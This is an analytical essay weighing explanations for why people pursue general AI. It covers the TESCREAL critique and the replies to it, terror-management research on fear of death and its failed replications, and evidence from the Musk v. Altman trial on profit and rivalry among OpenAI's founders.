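In 2023 Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, and in 2024 they published their full argument in the journal *First Monday*. Torres said in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, that they coined it because people such as Bostrom belonged to several movements at once, and listing them all after each name had become unmanageable.

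The seven differ a good deal in how directly they call for general AI.

| Ideology | Central idea | Does it call for general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits | As one means among several |
| Extropianism | Humans should settle space and create new kinds of mind, with little restraint on technology | As one means among several |
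| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI is coming, and people should help bring it about | Yes |
| Cosmism (modern) | Humans should merge with technology and re-engineer the universe | Yes, as a central means |
| Rationalism | People should learn to reason and decide better | No, though its founder came to it from AI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | No |
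| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Only if AI would improve that future |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out how Gebru and Torres studied these ideologies. They read what leading figures had written, used investigative reporting on who funds whom, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Their argument makes four claims:

- The seven ideologies share ancestors, members and money, so it makes sense to treat them as one movement.
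- Through transhumanism, they descend from the Anglo-American eugenics of the early twentieth century.
- They supply the reason for trying to build general AI.
- The effort harms people now, because of what it aims at and how its supporters justify it.

A reader could accept any of these claims without accepting the next. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the best-known reply, mostly discusses whether the ideologies form a single movement and whether they are dangerous. Brennan belongs to the rationalist and effective altruist communities and has friends at Anthropic. Torres calls themself an "ardent apostate" from the same world. Both therefore know the people involved and have reasons to be biased about them.

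### One movement or several?

The movements have overlapping memberships. Bostrom was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices for many years with the main organisation of effective altruism. Gebru says that people from the different movements attend the same conferences. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres name Musk, Thiel, Altman and several other current or former billionaires as supporters of these ideologies or of their vision of the future, and say that these supporters have together contributed tens of billions of dollars.

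Brennan accepts that many of these people share assumptions an outsider would find strange: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very odd, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on so much, such as choosing leaders by vote, that a medieval peasant might reasonably call it all "liberal democracy". But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, also asked Torres whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

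The sharpest disagreement is about whether to build general AI at all. Yudkowsky now says that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die, and he wants research to stop. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be enormously beneficial and that delaying it costs lives. Brennan told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026) that Andreessen expects something like the internet, while many people worried about AI safety expect AI either to kill everyone or to make them immortal and end material scarcity.

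Torres replied in the same article that "family disputes can be vicious", but that this family's members share nearly everything else. Torres also counts the "effective accelerationists", who campaign for rapid and unregulated development, as part of the movement, although the acronym does not include them. In Torres's view, they disagree with the effective altruists about timing, but both groups want a civilisation that spreads across many galaxies. Brennan partly agreed, remarking that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

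Both descriptions can be right. The similarities among these people help explain why they argue about the same strange questions. They are much less useful for predicting what any one person will do, because the label applies to both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who want opposite policies.

### Descent from eugenics

Eugenicists of the early twentieth century, including Huxley, tried to change human populations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave, which genetic engineering made possible. Its supporters hoped to change human traits within a single generation. Philosophers often call the modern version "liberal eugenics" because it leaves the choice to individuals instead of the state, and transhumanism fits this description. The descent from Huxley to modern transhumanism is thus fairly clear, and Brennan's essay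 does not dispute it.

People's present motives are harder to infer from this ancestry. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation. A doctor who looks for a correlation between smoking and cancer is using Galton's method without sharing his aims. Similarly, someone might want to slow ageing for reasons whose merit does not depend on Huxley.

Gebru and Torres answer that the old attitudes have survived along with the ideas. They point to Bostrom, who once listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intellectually able people might have more children, among possible threats to humanity's future. They also point to members of the movement who approvingly cite Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a book about race, class and IQ. The term "AGI" also reflects the emphasis on measured intelligence. Goertzel sees its similarity to the "g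 factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure, as a strength.

This is stronger evidence than ancestry alone, but Torres told Truthdig that their first article on the subject was a catalogue of some of the "more egregious and shocking instances". Such a catalogue shows that the attitudes exist in the movement, but not how common they are there or whether they are more common than among other wealthy and highly educated people. Even a widespread belief that some groups are less intelligent would be better evidence of whom developers might neglect than of why they want to build general AI.

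*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some critics also argue that the eugenic ancestry undermines the legitimacy of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A warning's origin may be a reason to check it carefully, but the objectionable beliefs of the first people to fear a superintelligent machine would not make the machine any safer.

### Did these ideas give anyone a reason to build?

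Some of the best evidence that transhumanist ideas set the goal of general AI comes from Altman. According to Religion News Service, he has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to found OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying so, since Yudkowsky by then fiercely opposed OpenAI's work, but the credit is specific and he could easily have left it out. Altman also has transhumanist interests himself. According to a 2025 newsletter by Torres, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), he was one of 25 people who signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains so that someone could later copy them into a computer.

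In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity and wrote that people should help. He changed his mind over the following years, so his ideas may still have helped to start the race he now opposes. But his opposition weakens the claim that the ideology drives the race now, since one of its most influential thinkers has concluded from much the same assumptions that the race should stop.

Longtermism also gives people reasons both to build AGI and to keep it under control. Torres explains its appeal with an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the part of the universe that humans could reach. An action that raised the chance of that future by only one part in 10^40 would be worth 10^18 lives in expectation, which is more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Torres concludes that longtermists are obsessed with AGI because, if it goes well, it would make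 this future possible. Torres's summary of their encyclopaedia entry, *TESCREAL*, describes the resulting belief as a duty to build AGI as quickly as possible while ensuring that its builders can control it.

A longtermist has reason to hurry toward AGI only if delay is itself dangerous, for instance because someone more reckless would build it first. If humanity's future could last a million years, waiting ten years would lose one part in 100,000 of it, so a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that longtermism can motivate criticism of AGI or be used to present its pursuit as necessary.

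Brennan thinks the disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is mainly about facts. Someone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, whether or not they care about people in the distant future. Brennan adds that longtermists generally see it as an unwelcome paradox that tiny probabilities of vast benefits seem to justify terrible acts. Brennan also says that the people who reorganise their lives around AI think the danger is large and near.

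Critics sometimes use the word "longtermist" too freely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies it to Andreessen's claim that slowing AI amounts to "a form of murder". He means deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Someone with no interest in the far future could want to build AI to prevent those deaths, just as they could want to build it to cure diseases.

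The mistrust behind the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that rationalists and effective altruists also mattered because they had spent years arguing that superhuman AI was possible and dangerous. Anyone who believed them and thought it would be built anyway had a reason to build it first and more carefully, even without wanting to live forever or exceed the human mind.

Gebru sees the fear of apocalypse and the hope of utopia as "two sides of the same coin", because both assume that superintelligence would decide humanity's fate. But her account of Musk suggests a simpler motive. She says that whenever he loses control of a company building AGI, he warns of disaster and then announces his own company. If she is right, he mostly wants control and uses the ideology to justify it.

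Gebru also acknowledges that the researchers who developed deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, mostly came from elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had worked on it for decades without belonging to the movement. Torres recalls that, as a longtermist, they found it hard to persuade such researchers to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru says DeepMind and OpenAI later brought these researchers and the movement together. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever, for example, co-founded OpenAI. This history lends some support to the philosopher Seth Lazar, who told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that people have good reason to be upset about a movement they consider dangerous and often racist.

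### Do the harms follow?

Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do any task is inherently unsafe because nobody can design adequate tests for it. Such systems also use a lot of energy and data, and this mostly harms people who are already marginalised. Describing the systems as humanlike makes it easier for companies to avoid responsibility for them. Talk of existential risk also lets a company present itself as humanity's protector while it sells unsafe products.

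Most of these harms would arise whatever the builders' motives were. A company interested only in profit would also want one product it could sell for every task, and would train it on as much data as it could get. The harms may be as serious as Gebru and Torres say, but that is not evidence that transhumanism caused them.

The ideology may do more to explain why some people tolerate the harms. Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they cause along the way. Gebru recalls that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She contrasts the talk of utopia with the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said he lost his family because of the state he was in after five months of the work. Brennan replies that large effective altruist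 funders support both present and future people, and that what is good for humanity in the short run is usually good for it in the long run. This fairly describes how those funders divide their grants, but it doesn't answer a complaint about how an AI company treats its workers.

### Early believers and today's money

Torres's account of the balance of motives has varied. In July 2025 they told Midlane that capitalism was "a big part of the equation" and that utopian ideologies were the other half. They said that the AI companies came into existence "almost entirely" because of these ideologies, but that much of what drives Zuckerberg and the people who run Google and Amazon is a commitment to capitalism. In the 2025 newsletter they wrote that building AGI was at first about utopia rather than profit, but that profit had since become a significant driver. In September 2026, Torres wrote in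 *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that the heads of the AI companies are "driven by bizarre TESCREAL fantasies", such as uploading their minds and owning entire galaxies.

The 2025 version fits the evidence better. DeepMind's links were through Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Yudkowsky, who made the introduction to Thiel. Anthropic's links were through both people and money. Religion News Service reports that many of its founders had ties to effective altruism and that it started with funding from backers associated with that movement. The largest of these early investors was Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist and cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. About $500 million from his exchange, FTX, went to Anthropic.

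According to Gebru, that sum was most of what Anthropic had at the time. By July 2025, Amodei had raised about forty times as much, and he had pitched investors on efficiency. DeepMind had gone through a similar change a decade earlier, when Thiel found it too expensive and Google bought it. Believers could fund a start-up, but general AI soon cost more than they could or would spend.

Gebru and Torres can reply that the people who pay for general AI need not share the ideology. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is based on their paper, notes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these views. The paper's claim is about what drives the race as a whole, and an ideology could in principle drive it even if many of the people doing the work do not believe in it. But either someone who does believe in it has to keep funding the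 work, or the funders must have another reason to want general AI. Google had such a reason in 2014 if it expected DeepMind's work to improve its products, and investors who expect a return have one now.

The goal has also spread well beyond the original circle. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Their founders would not have needed to read Kurzweil or Yudkowsky, though some may have, because by then DeepMind had shown that a company could pursue general AI openly and sell itself to one of the richest firms in the world.

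## Is an unspoken wish to escape death at work?

Some people think that a person who builds general AI may be driven by a wish to escape death that he doesn't acknowledge, even if he has never read a transhumanist. He may be sincere when he talks about cures, discovery or rivals, but they think this wish underlies those reasons. Because he doesn't acknowledge it, they look for evidence in history, in resemblances between AI and religion, and in experiments on how people react to the thought of dying.

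Some people express the wish openly. Ray Kurzweil was 22 when his father died of a heart attack, and he has said that this loss first drew him to the possibilities of future technology. He has kept 50 boxes of his father's belongings and expects AI to use them to re-create his father, according to the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (unrelated to Amodei's essay of the same title). It is harder to tell whether builders who don't express such a wish also have one.

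### Four versions of the claim

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt opened *The Human Condition* (1958) with the launch of the first satellite. She was struck that people greeted it with relief, as a first "step toward escape from men's imprisonment to the earth". She saw the same desire in attempts to create life in a test tube and to breed superior human beings. She suspected that a "wish to escape the human condition" also lay behind the hope of living far beyond a hundred. The future man scientists promised seemed to her in "rebellion against human existence as it has been given", and seemed to want to exchange it for something he had made himself.

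This is different from fearing death. If a lucky mutation let everyone live to 200, a person who feared death would be delighted, but Arendt's rebel would still want to redesign the body. If Arendt is right, AI builders will be drawn to other projects that replace what nature gave us, and a cure that leaves human nature alone will not satisfy them. Altman's investments in reversing ageing and in brain interfaces fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that rich people who understand technology invest in many kinds of it.

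According to *Coping with mortality salience*, the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that avoiding death motivates much of what people do. Psychologists who developed his idea distinguish two ways of coping, described in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Literal immortality is the hope of continuing to live after the body dies, for example in heaven. Symbolic immortality comes from contributing to something that will outlast us, such as a family or a nation.

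An AI builder might hope for literal immortality, if the machine can keep him alive, or for symbolic immortality, if people remember him for building it. If Becker is right, the builders who fear death most will be the most committed, and those who are sure of an afterlife will feel less need of AI. But including symbolic immortality makes the theory so broad that it could explain Hinton's love of discovery as easily as writing a novel or founding a hospital.

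In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble argued that technology and religion "have evolved together", so that technology remains "suffused with religious belief", as quoted in the blog post *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. He meant this literally, as a claim about the past. His chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", traces a fascination with godlike, disembodied intelligence through figures such as George Boole, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, and presents it as a step towards personal immortality.

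If Noble is right, we should find religious hopes in the private papers of AI's pioneers, and less enthusiasm for general AI in places Christianity did not shape. The second prediction looks doubtful, since by 2020 there were general AI projects in 37 countries. However, some of their founders may have copied the goal without sharing the hopes that first inspired it. Someone looking for this pattern may also see it where it does not exist. A 1998 review in In Trust magazine, *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, praised the book's history but said that Noble "sometimes strains to fit it all into his grand pattern".

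In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular science books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found three elements in both: a feeling of not belonging in the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. People in the AI version escape the limits of the body by moving their minds into machines. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci described this belief as ubiquitous in public discussion of AI.

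Geraci's account predicts that builders will hope for all three things together, but few of their own statements express all three. Amodei hopes for longer lives and a better world, but he leaves mind uploading out of his forecast and criticises leaders who see technology in religious terms. Zuckerberg and Suleyman want a powerful tool that leaves people much as they are. Geraci's pattern fits the writers he studied, such as Kurzweil and Moravec, much better than the people now running AI companies.

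Similar language is also weak evidence of a similar motive. SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) notes that Andreessen's manifesto is written like a creed, with many sentences beginning "we believe". But an investor who wants the public on his side might choose that form because it is stirring. In *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls transhumanism both the latest form of "mortality denial" and "a marketing strategy for new technology". If he is right about the marketing, the wish to escape death may belong mainly to the customers, since a company can profit from that wish without sharing it.

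### Reminding people of death

Becker's idea is the only one of the four that psychologists have tested in a large programme of experiments, under the name terror management theory. According to the theory, people know they will die, which could terrify them, and they manage that terror by holding on to their culture's values, their self-esteem and their close relationships. If so, reminding people of death should make them hold on to these more strongly.

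In a typical experiment, half the participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. The others write about something else, such as watching television or dental pain. After a short distraction, everyone reads one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic author more strongly than the others do, a reaction psychologists call worldview defence.

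For years the evidence looked strong. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* cites a meta-analysis that statistically combined 164 earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between death reminders and the predicted reactions. That is a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between people who were reminded of death and people who weren't, which is large for social psychology. But many of the studies were small, and the first had only 32 participants.

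In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment with 2,220 participants at 21 laboratories in the United States. They also tested whether expert help matters by randomly assigning laboratories either to work from the published description alone or to follow a procedure that included advice and informal tips from several of the original authors.

Neither group found the effect. Across all the laboratories, participants who had written about death favoured the pro-American author 0.07 standard deviations more than the others did, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the older average. The comparison is rough because the older studies measured many different reactions, but that seems unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

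Defenders of the theory had two replies. The first was that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when an unusual political mood could have changed how Americans reacted to essays about America. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that at least one of the original authors would not have run the study then. The second reply came from Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders. They pointed out that the published plan had called for at least 40 participants in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect.

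Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Some combinations kept only the larger laboratories. Others kept only white participants born in the United States who identified strongly with the country, among whom the effect should be easiest to see. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, not merely a lack of evidence for it. This answers Chatard's objection well, because it shows how much his result depends on one choice among many defensible ones. It doesn't answer the objection about timing, but failed replications from other times and places help with that. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports one, with 101 Norwegians and then 784 participants in the United States. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in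 *Not so terrifying after all?*, added several more.

The theory's claim that reminders of death put death into people's minds has held up. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested about 3,400 people at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Participants wrote about either death or dental pain, then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words. Researchers have failed to reliably reproduce the next step, in which the thought of death makes people defend their values.

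These experiments don't show that Becker was wrong. Writing for a few minutes is very different from losing a parent, and a fear that doesn't change a student's opinion of an essay could still shape a career over thirty years. But they were the main scientific support for his idea, and anyone who now says that fear of death drives AI builders can't rely on them with much confidence.

### Do death reminders make longer life more attractive?

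A few experiments come closer to the question because they concern indefinite life extension, meaning medicine that would let people live as long as they liked. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, found that thinking about death made less religious participants more supportive of life extension and lowered their belief in an afterlife. The result suggests that medicine and religion can be competing ways to meet the same need, as Becker's idea would lead us to expect in a mostly secular industry.

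Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020), in *Natural but not supernatural literal immortality affirmation*, took the reverse approach with 360 atheists. After a death reminder, those who had read about an afterlife still defended their worldview, but those who had read that medicine might extend life indefinitely did not. However, the experiment relies on death reminders causing this defensiveness, an effect the large replications could not find.

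In another experiment, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, asked 110 students to write about death and then read one article, about life extension, the afterlife or teleportation. Men who read about life extension later completed an average of 1.58 word fragments with death-related words, compared with 2.13 for men who read about teleportation and 2.65 for men who read about the afterlife. Teleportation is the fair comparison for life extension, because it is also an exciting technology but has nothing to do with death, and the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Only 34 of the students were men, so each average rests on about a dozen people.

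The evidence on mind uploading comes from surveys. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 people to judge a fictional scientist who copies his brain into a computer while his body dies. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers. People who felt their lives mattered approved less. Earlier research had found that people more anxious about death approved more.

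All of this is consistent with Becker. People who have no other form of immortality, and who feel the lack of it, are more willing to accept a technological one. But the effect of afterlife beliefs could also have a simpler explanation. Someone who believes in souls may think that the scientist has killed himself and left a program running. They would object to uploading even if they were not afraid of death.

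None of these researchers measured support for general AI, and their participants were mostly students and paid online volunteers. *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* links a strong fear of death to wanting a longer life, but suggests that only a minority of people may wish to overcome death completely. It describes the wish for an unusually long but realistic lifespan as another possible response to the fear. Someone who responds this way might take up running to live longer, without being interested in AI.

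### Rescue just in time

If builders secretly hope that AI will save them from death, they might expect it to arrive within their lifetimes. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that several of her male colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the two years matched in every case.

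Maes presented this in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", but she did not write it up or keep the data. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine tells the story in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, where he proposes a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Under this law, most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them. Kelly also collected predictions about the singularity himself and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming that everyone would live to 100.

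Kelly also suggested an explanation other than fear, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so picture a future they might live to see. If he is right, even a perfect match between predicted dates and the predictors' lifetimes would not show that the predictors hoped to escape death.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a stricter version of the law, that people expect human-level AI near the very end of their lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years before or after the expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that window.

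Their paper contains a known error, but it doesn't affect the test of the law, which used only ages and dates. The error affects their separate finding that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the predictor was an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups.

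*The Maes-Garreau Law* by AI Impacts reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and how far away they predicted AI to be. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were about eighty, a thirty-year-old would put it fifty years away and a seventy-year-old only ten, so older people would give much shorter estimates. Armstrong and Sotala also failed to find this pattern using a different method, but they used an earlier version of the same data, so the two results are not fully independent.

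AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas mind uploading or a singularity might. The law could therefore fail for predictions of human-level AI and still hold for predictions of the other two, which Maes and Kelly looked at. Kurzweil, for example, predicted in 2024, at about 76, that by 2029 medicine would be giving careful people back a year of life for every year that passed.

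The caveat matters less for builders who expect general AI to lead quickly to longer lives. If AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, as Amodei says, then living until powerful AI arrives may be enough to live much longer. A better test would include only people who believe this and check whether the older ones expect general AI sooner. But that test is getting harder to run, because a five-year forecast falls within the lifetime of almost everyone who might make it, and someone who thinks that general AI is already here, as Huang said in September 2026, is not predicting that it will arrive near the end of their life.

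### What would count against a hidden motive?

A follower of Becker can fit almost anything a builder says to the claim that he wants to escape death. If he says he wants to live for ever, that supports the claim directly. If he says he rarely thinks about death, he is repressing the thought. If he only wants people to remember his work, he is seeking symbolic immortality, and if he cares more about his children than his work, he hopes to live on through them. Metzinger's examples of mortality denial include good communists, pious Catholics and complacent secular humanists, so by that standard the people campaigning to stop AI are denying death too.

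A fear of death that everyone shares can't explain why only a few people build general AI. An explanation has to identify how the builders differ from everyone else, which also makes it testable. We could compare AI researchers with engineers of the same age, income and religion who design aircraft engines. If the AI researchers were no more anxious about death, that would count against the claim that an unspoken wish to escape it drives their work. It would also count against the claim if builders who are confident of an afterlife worked just as eagerly as those who expect nothing after death, or if builders carried on unchanged after someone else had found a way to stop ageing.

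Even if we could prove that a builder fears death, we could not predict from that alone what he will do. Someone terrified of dying who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has an excellent reason to stop it. Yudkowsky came from the same transhumanist circles as Kurzweil, and he wants the research to end. Fear of death pushes someone towards building AI only if he also thinks it is more likely to save him than to kill him, and whether his hopes distort that judgement is a separate question.

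If someone insists that the builders have this wish whatever they say, feel or do, nothing could show the claim to be false, but we also could not use it to predict what the builders will do. For example, it would not help us judge whether a company would slow down if a safer route to longer life appeared, or whether its investors would pay for general AI if it promised no cures.

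## Do profit and rivalry explain the investment better?

Profit and rivalry explain today's investment much better than a wish to surpass human limits does, but they don't fully explain why anyone started building general AI. They are also easier to check than an unspoken fear of death, because companies publish accounts and courts can order founders to hand over private messages. In 2024 Elon Musk sued Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, with whom he had founded OpenAI as a non-profit, for turning it into a business. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and made public many emails and journal entries from a time when general AI had no customers.

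### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

In an email of 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and Musk agreed.

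Google mattered because it owned DeepMind. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. Ten years later, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he told the jury that OpenAI began as a non-profit because he worried about safety and did not want companies like Google to have sole control of AI's future.

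The 2015 emails about founding OpenAI contain nothing about disease or longer life. This is only weak evidence against the hope of surpassing human limits as a motive, because Altman had no need to persuade Musk that AI was important, and the lawyers who assembled the record were looking for promises about money and control. Altman may also have stressed Google because he knew that Musk already distrusted it. Even so, the emails are good evidence that rivalry was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, since both men gave it as a reason in private and acted on it within months.

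Altman argued that somebody would build general AI, so it mattered who did. The rivalry was not over customers, and this kind of rivalry can exist without a market. But it depends on believing that general AI is possible, which most researchers in 2015 would have thought eccentric.

Money mattered to the first researchers, though not above everything else. When Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, but added that he thought the mission motivated them all. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, compared with $275,000 and some shares at OpenAI. Someone who accepts such a cut wants something besides present income, which could be the mission, the problem, the colleagues or the chance of a fortune later.

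### Who would control the machine?

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed more money than donors would give. That July Ilya Sutskever, one of the four founders, estimated that general AI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. The founders considered forming a for-profit company but argued over who would control it. Under one plan, Musk would have held a majority of the shares and appointed four members of a twelve-person board, while the other three founders would have had one seat each. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as more investors joined.

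In September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Brockman. He warned that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they all feared Demis Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

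In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed and that they could not tell what was driving him. If colleagues of nearly two years could not tell, outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from his essays. The two men also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their own decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk's control sooner. The admission did not make them look good to its readers, so it is believable evidence that money influenced them and that they thought it should not have.

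At the trial, each side accused the other of wanting money or power. Bloomberg reports that Musk suspected his co-founders of wanting a for-profit company in which they would own as many shares as possible. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports Altman's reply that no single person should control general AI. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he wanted $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling general AI. If that account is right, Musk wanted the money partly to pursue a grand hope, but that hope was to settle another planet rather than to lengthen lives or enhance minds.

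### Brockman's billion

In August or September 2017, depending on the report, Brockman wrote in his private journal about whether to accept Musk's leadership or raise money without him. He called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), he also thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". That November he wrote that it would be nice to be making billions.

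Brockman invested nothing, and by the trial his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes him as one of the largest individual shareholders. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) reports that he told a prospective donor in 2015 that he would give OpenAI $100,000 himself, but never did. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman why he had not given the other $29 billion to the non-profit. Local News Matters, a news site in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that Brockman struggled to answer directly. He explained the note by saying that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

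Brockman concedes in his explanation that he wanted to be rich. The defence's better argument was that he also wanted other things, and OpenAI published longer extracts from his journal to show this. Musk's lawyers had quoted his conclusion that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a company that pursues a public purpose as well as profit. In the longer extract, Sutskever says that his preferences are not fixed and that the non-profit could also make him happy. Brockman then lists his options in order: a b-corp with suitable controls, a non-profit with plenty of funding, and leaving to start something new. A man interested only in money would probably not have ranked a non-profit above starting his own company. OpenAI also chose which extracts to publish, but missing context seems unlikely to reverse that ranking.

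Brockman also wrote in the journal that Musk was not going to risk his personal money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that general AI would arrive first and change everything, Brockman wondered, "then why not?" Musk donated $38 million in total, after OpenAI had announced that he and others would commit $1 billion. But he could have greatly feared general AI and still thought that giving OpenAI more money would be a waste. By OpenAI's own account, he thought it had no chance of success without billions of dollars.

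On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether the founders had betrayed a charity, as the title of Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) indicates. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer called the decision substantive, saying it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Molo said he would appeal. The verdict did not establish anyone's motive for building general AI. Even if the jurors had reached Musk's allegations, they would have decided whether his co-founders broke a commitment about how to build it, which people can do for noble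 or selfish reasons.

### A definition in dollars

OpenAI's charter defines general AI by its ability to outperform people at "economically valuable work". This wording alone is weak evidence of a commercial aim. It does leave out much that people value, such as raising their own children, and it covers many tasks that have nothing to do with human limits, such as processing invoices. But work is also a convenient measure of whether a machine is generally capable.

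OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, defined general AI in more openly commercial terms. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to consider general AI achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. This definition could include a sufficiently profitable advertising system but would exclude a machine that found a cure for Alzheimer's disease and gave it away.

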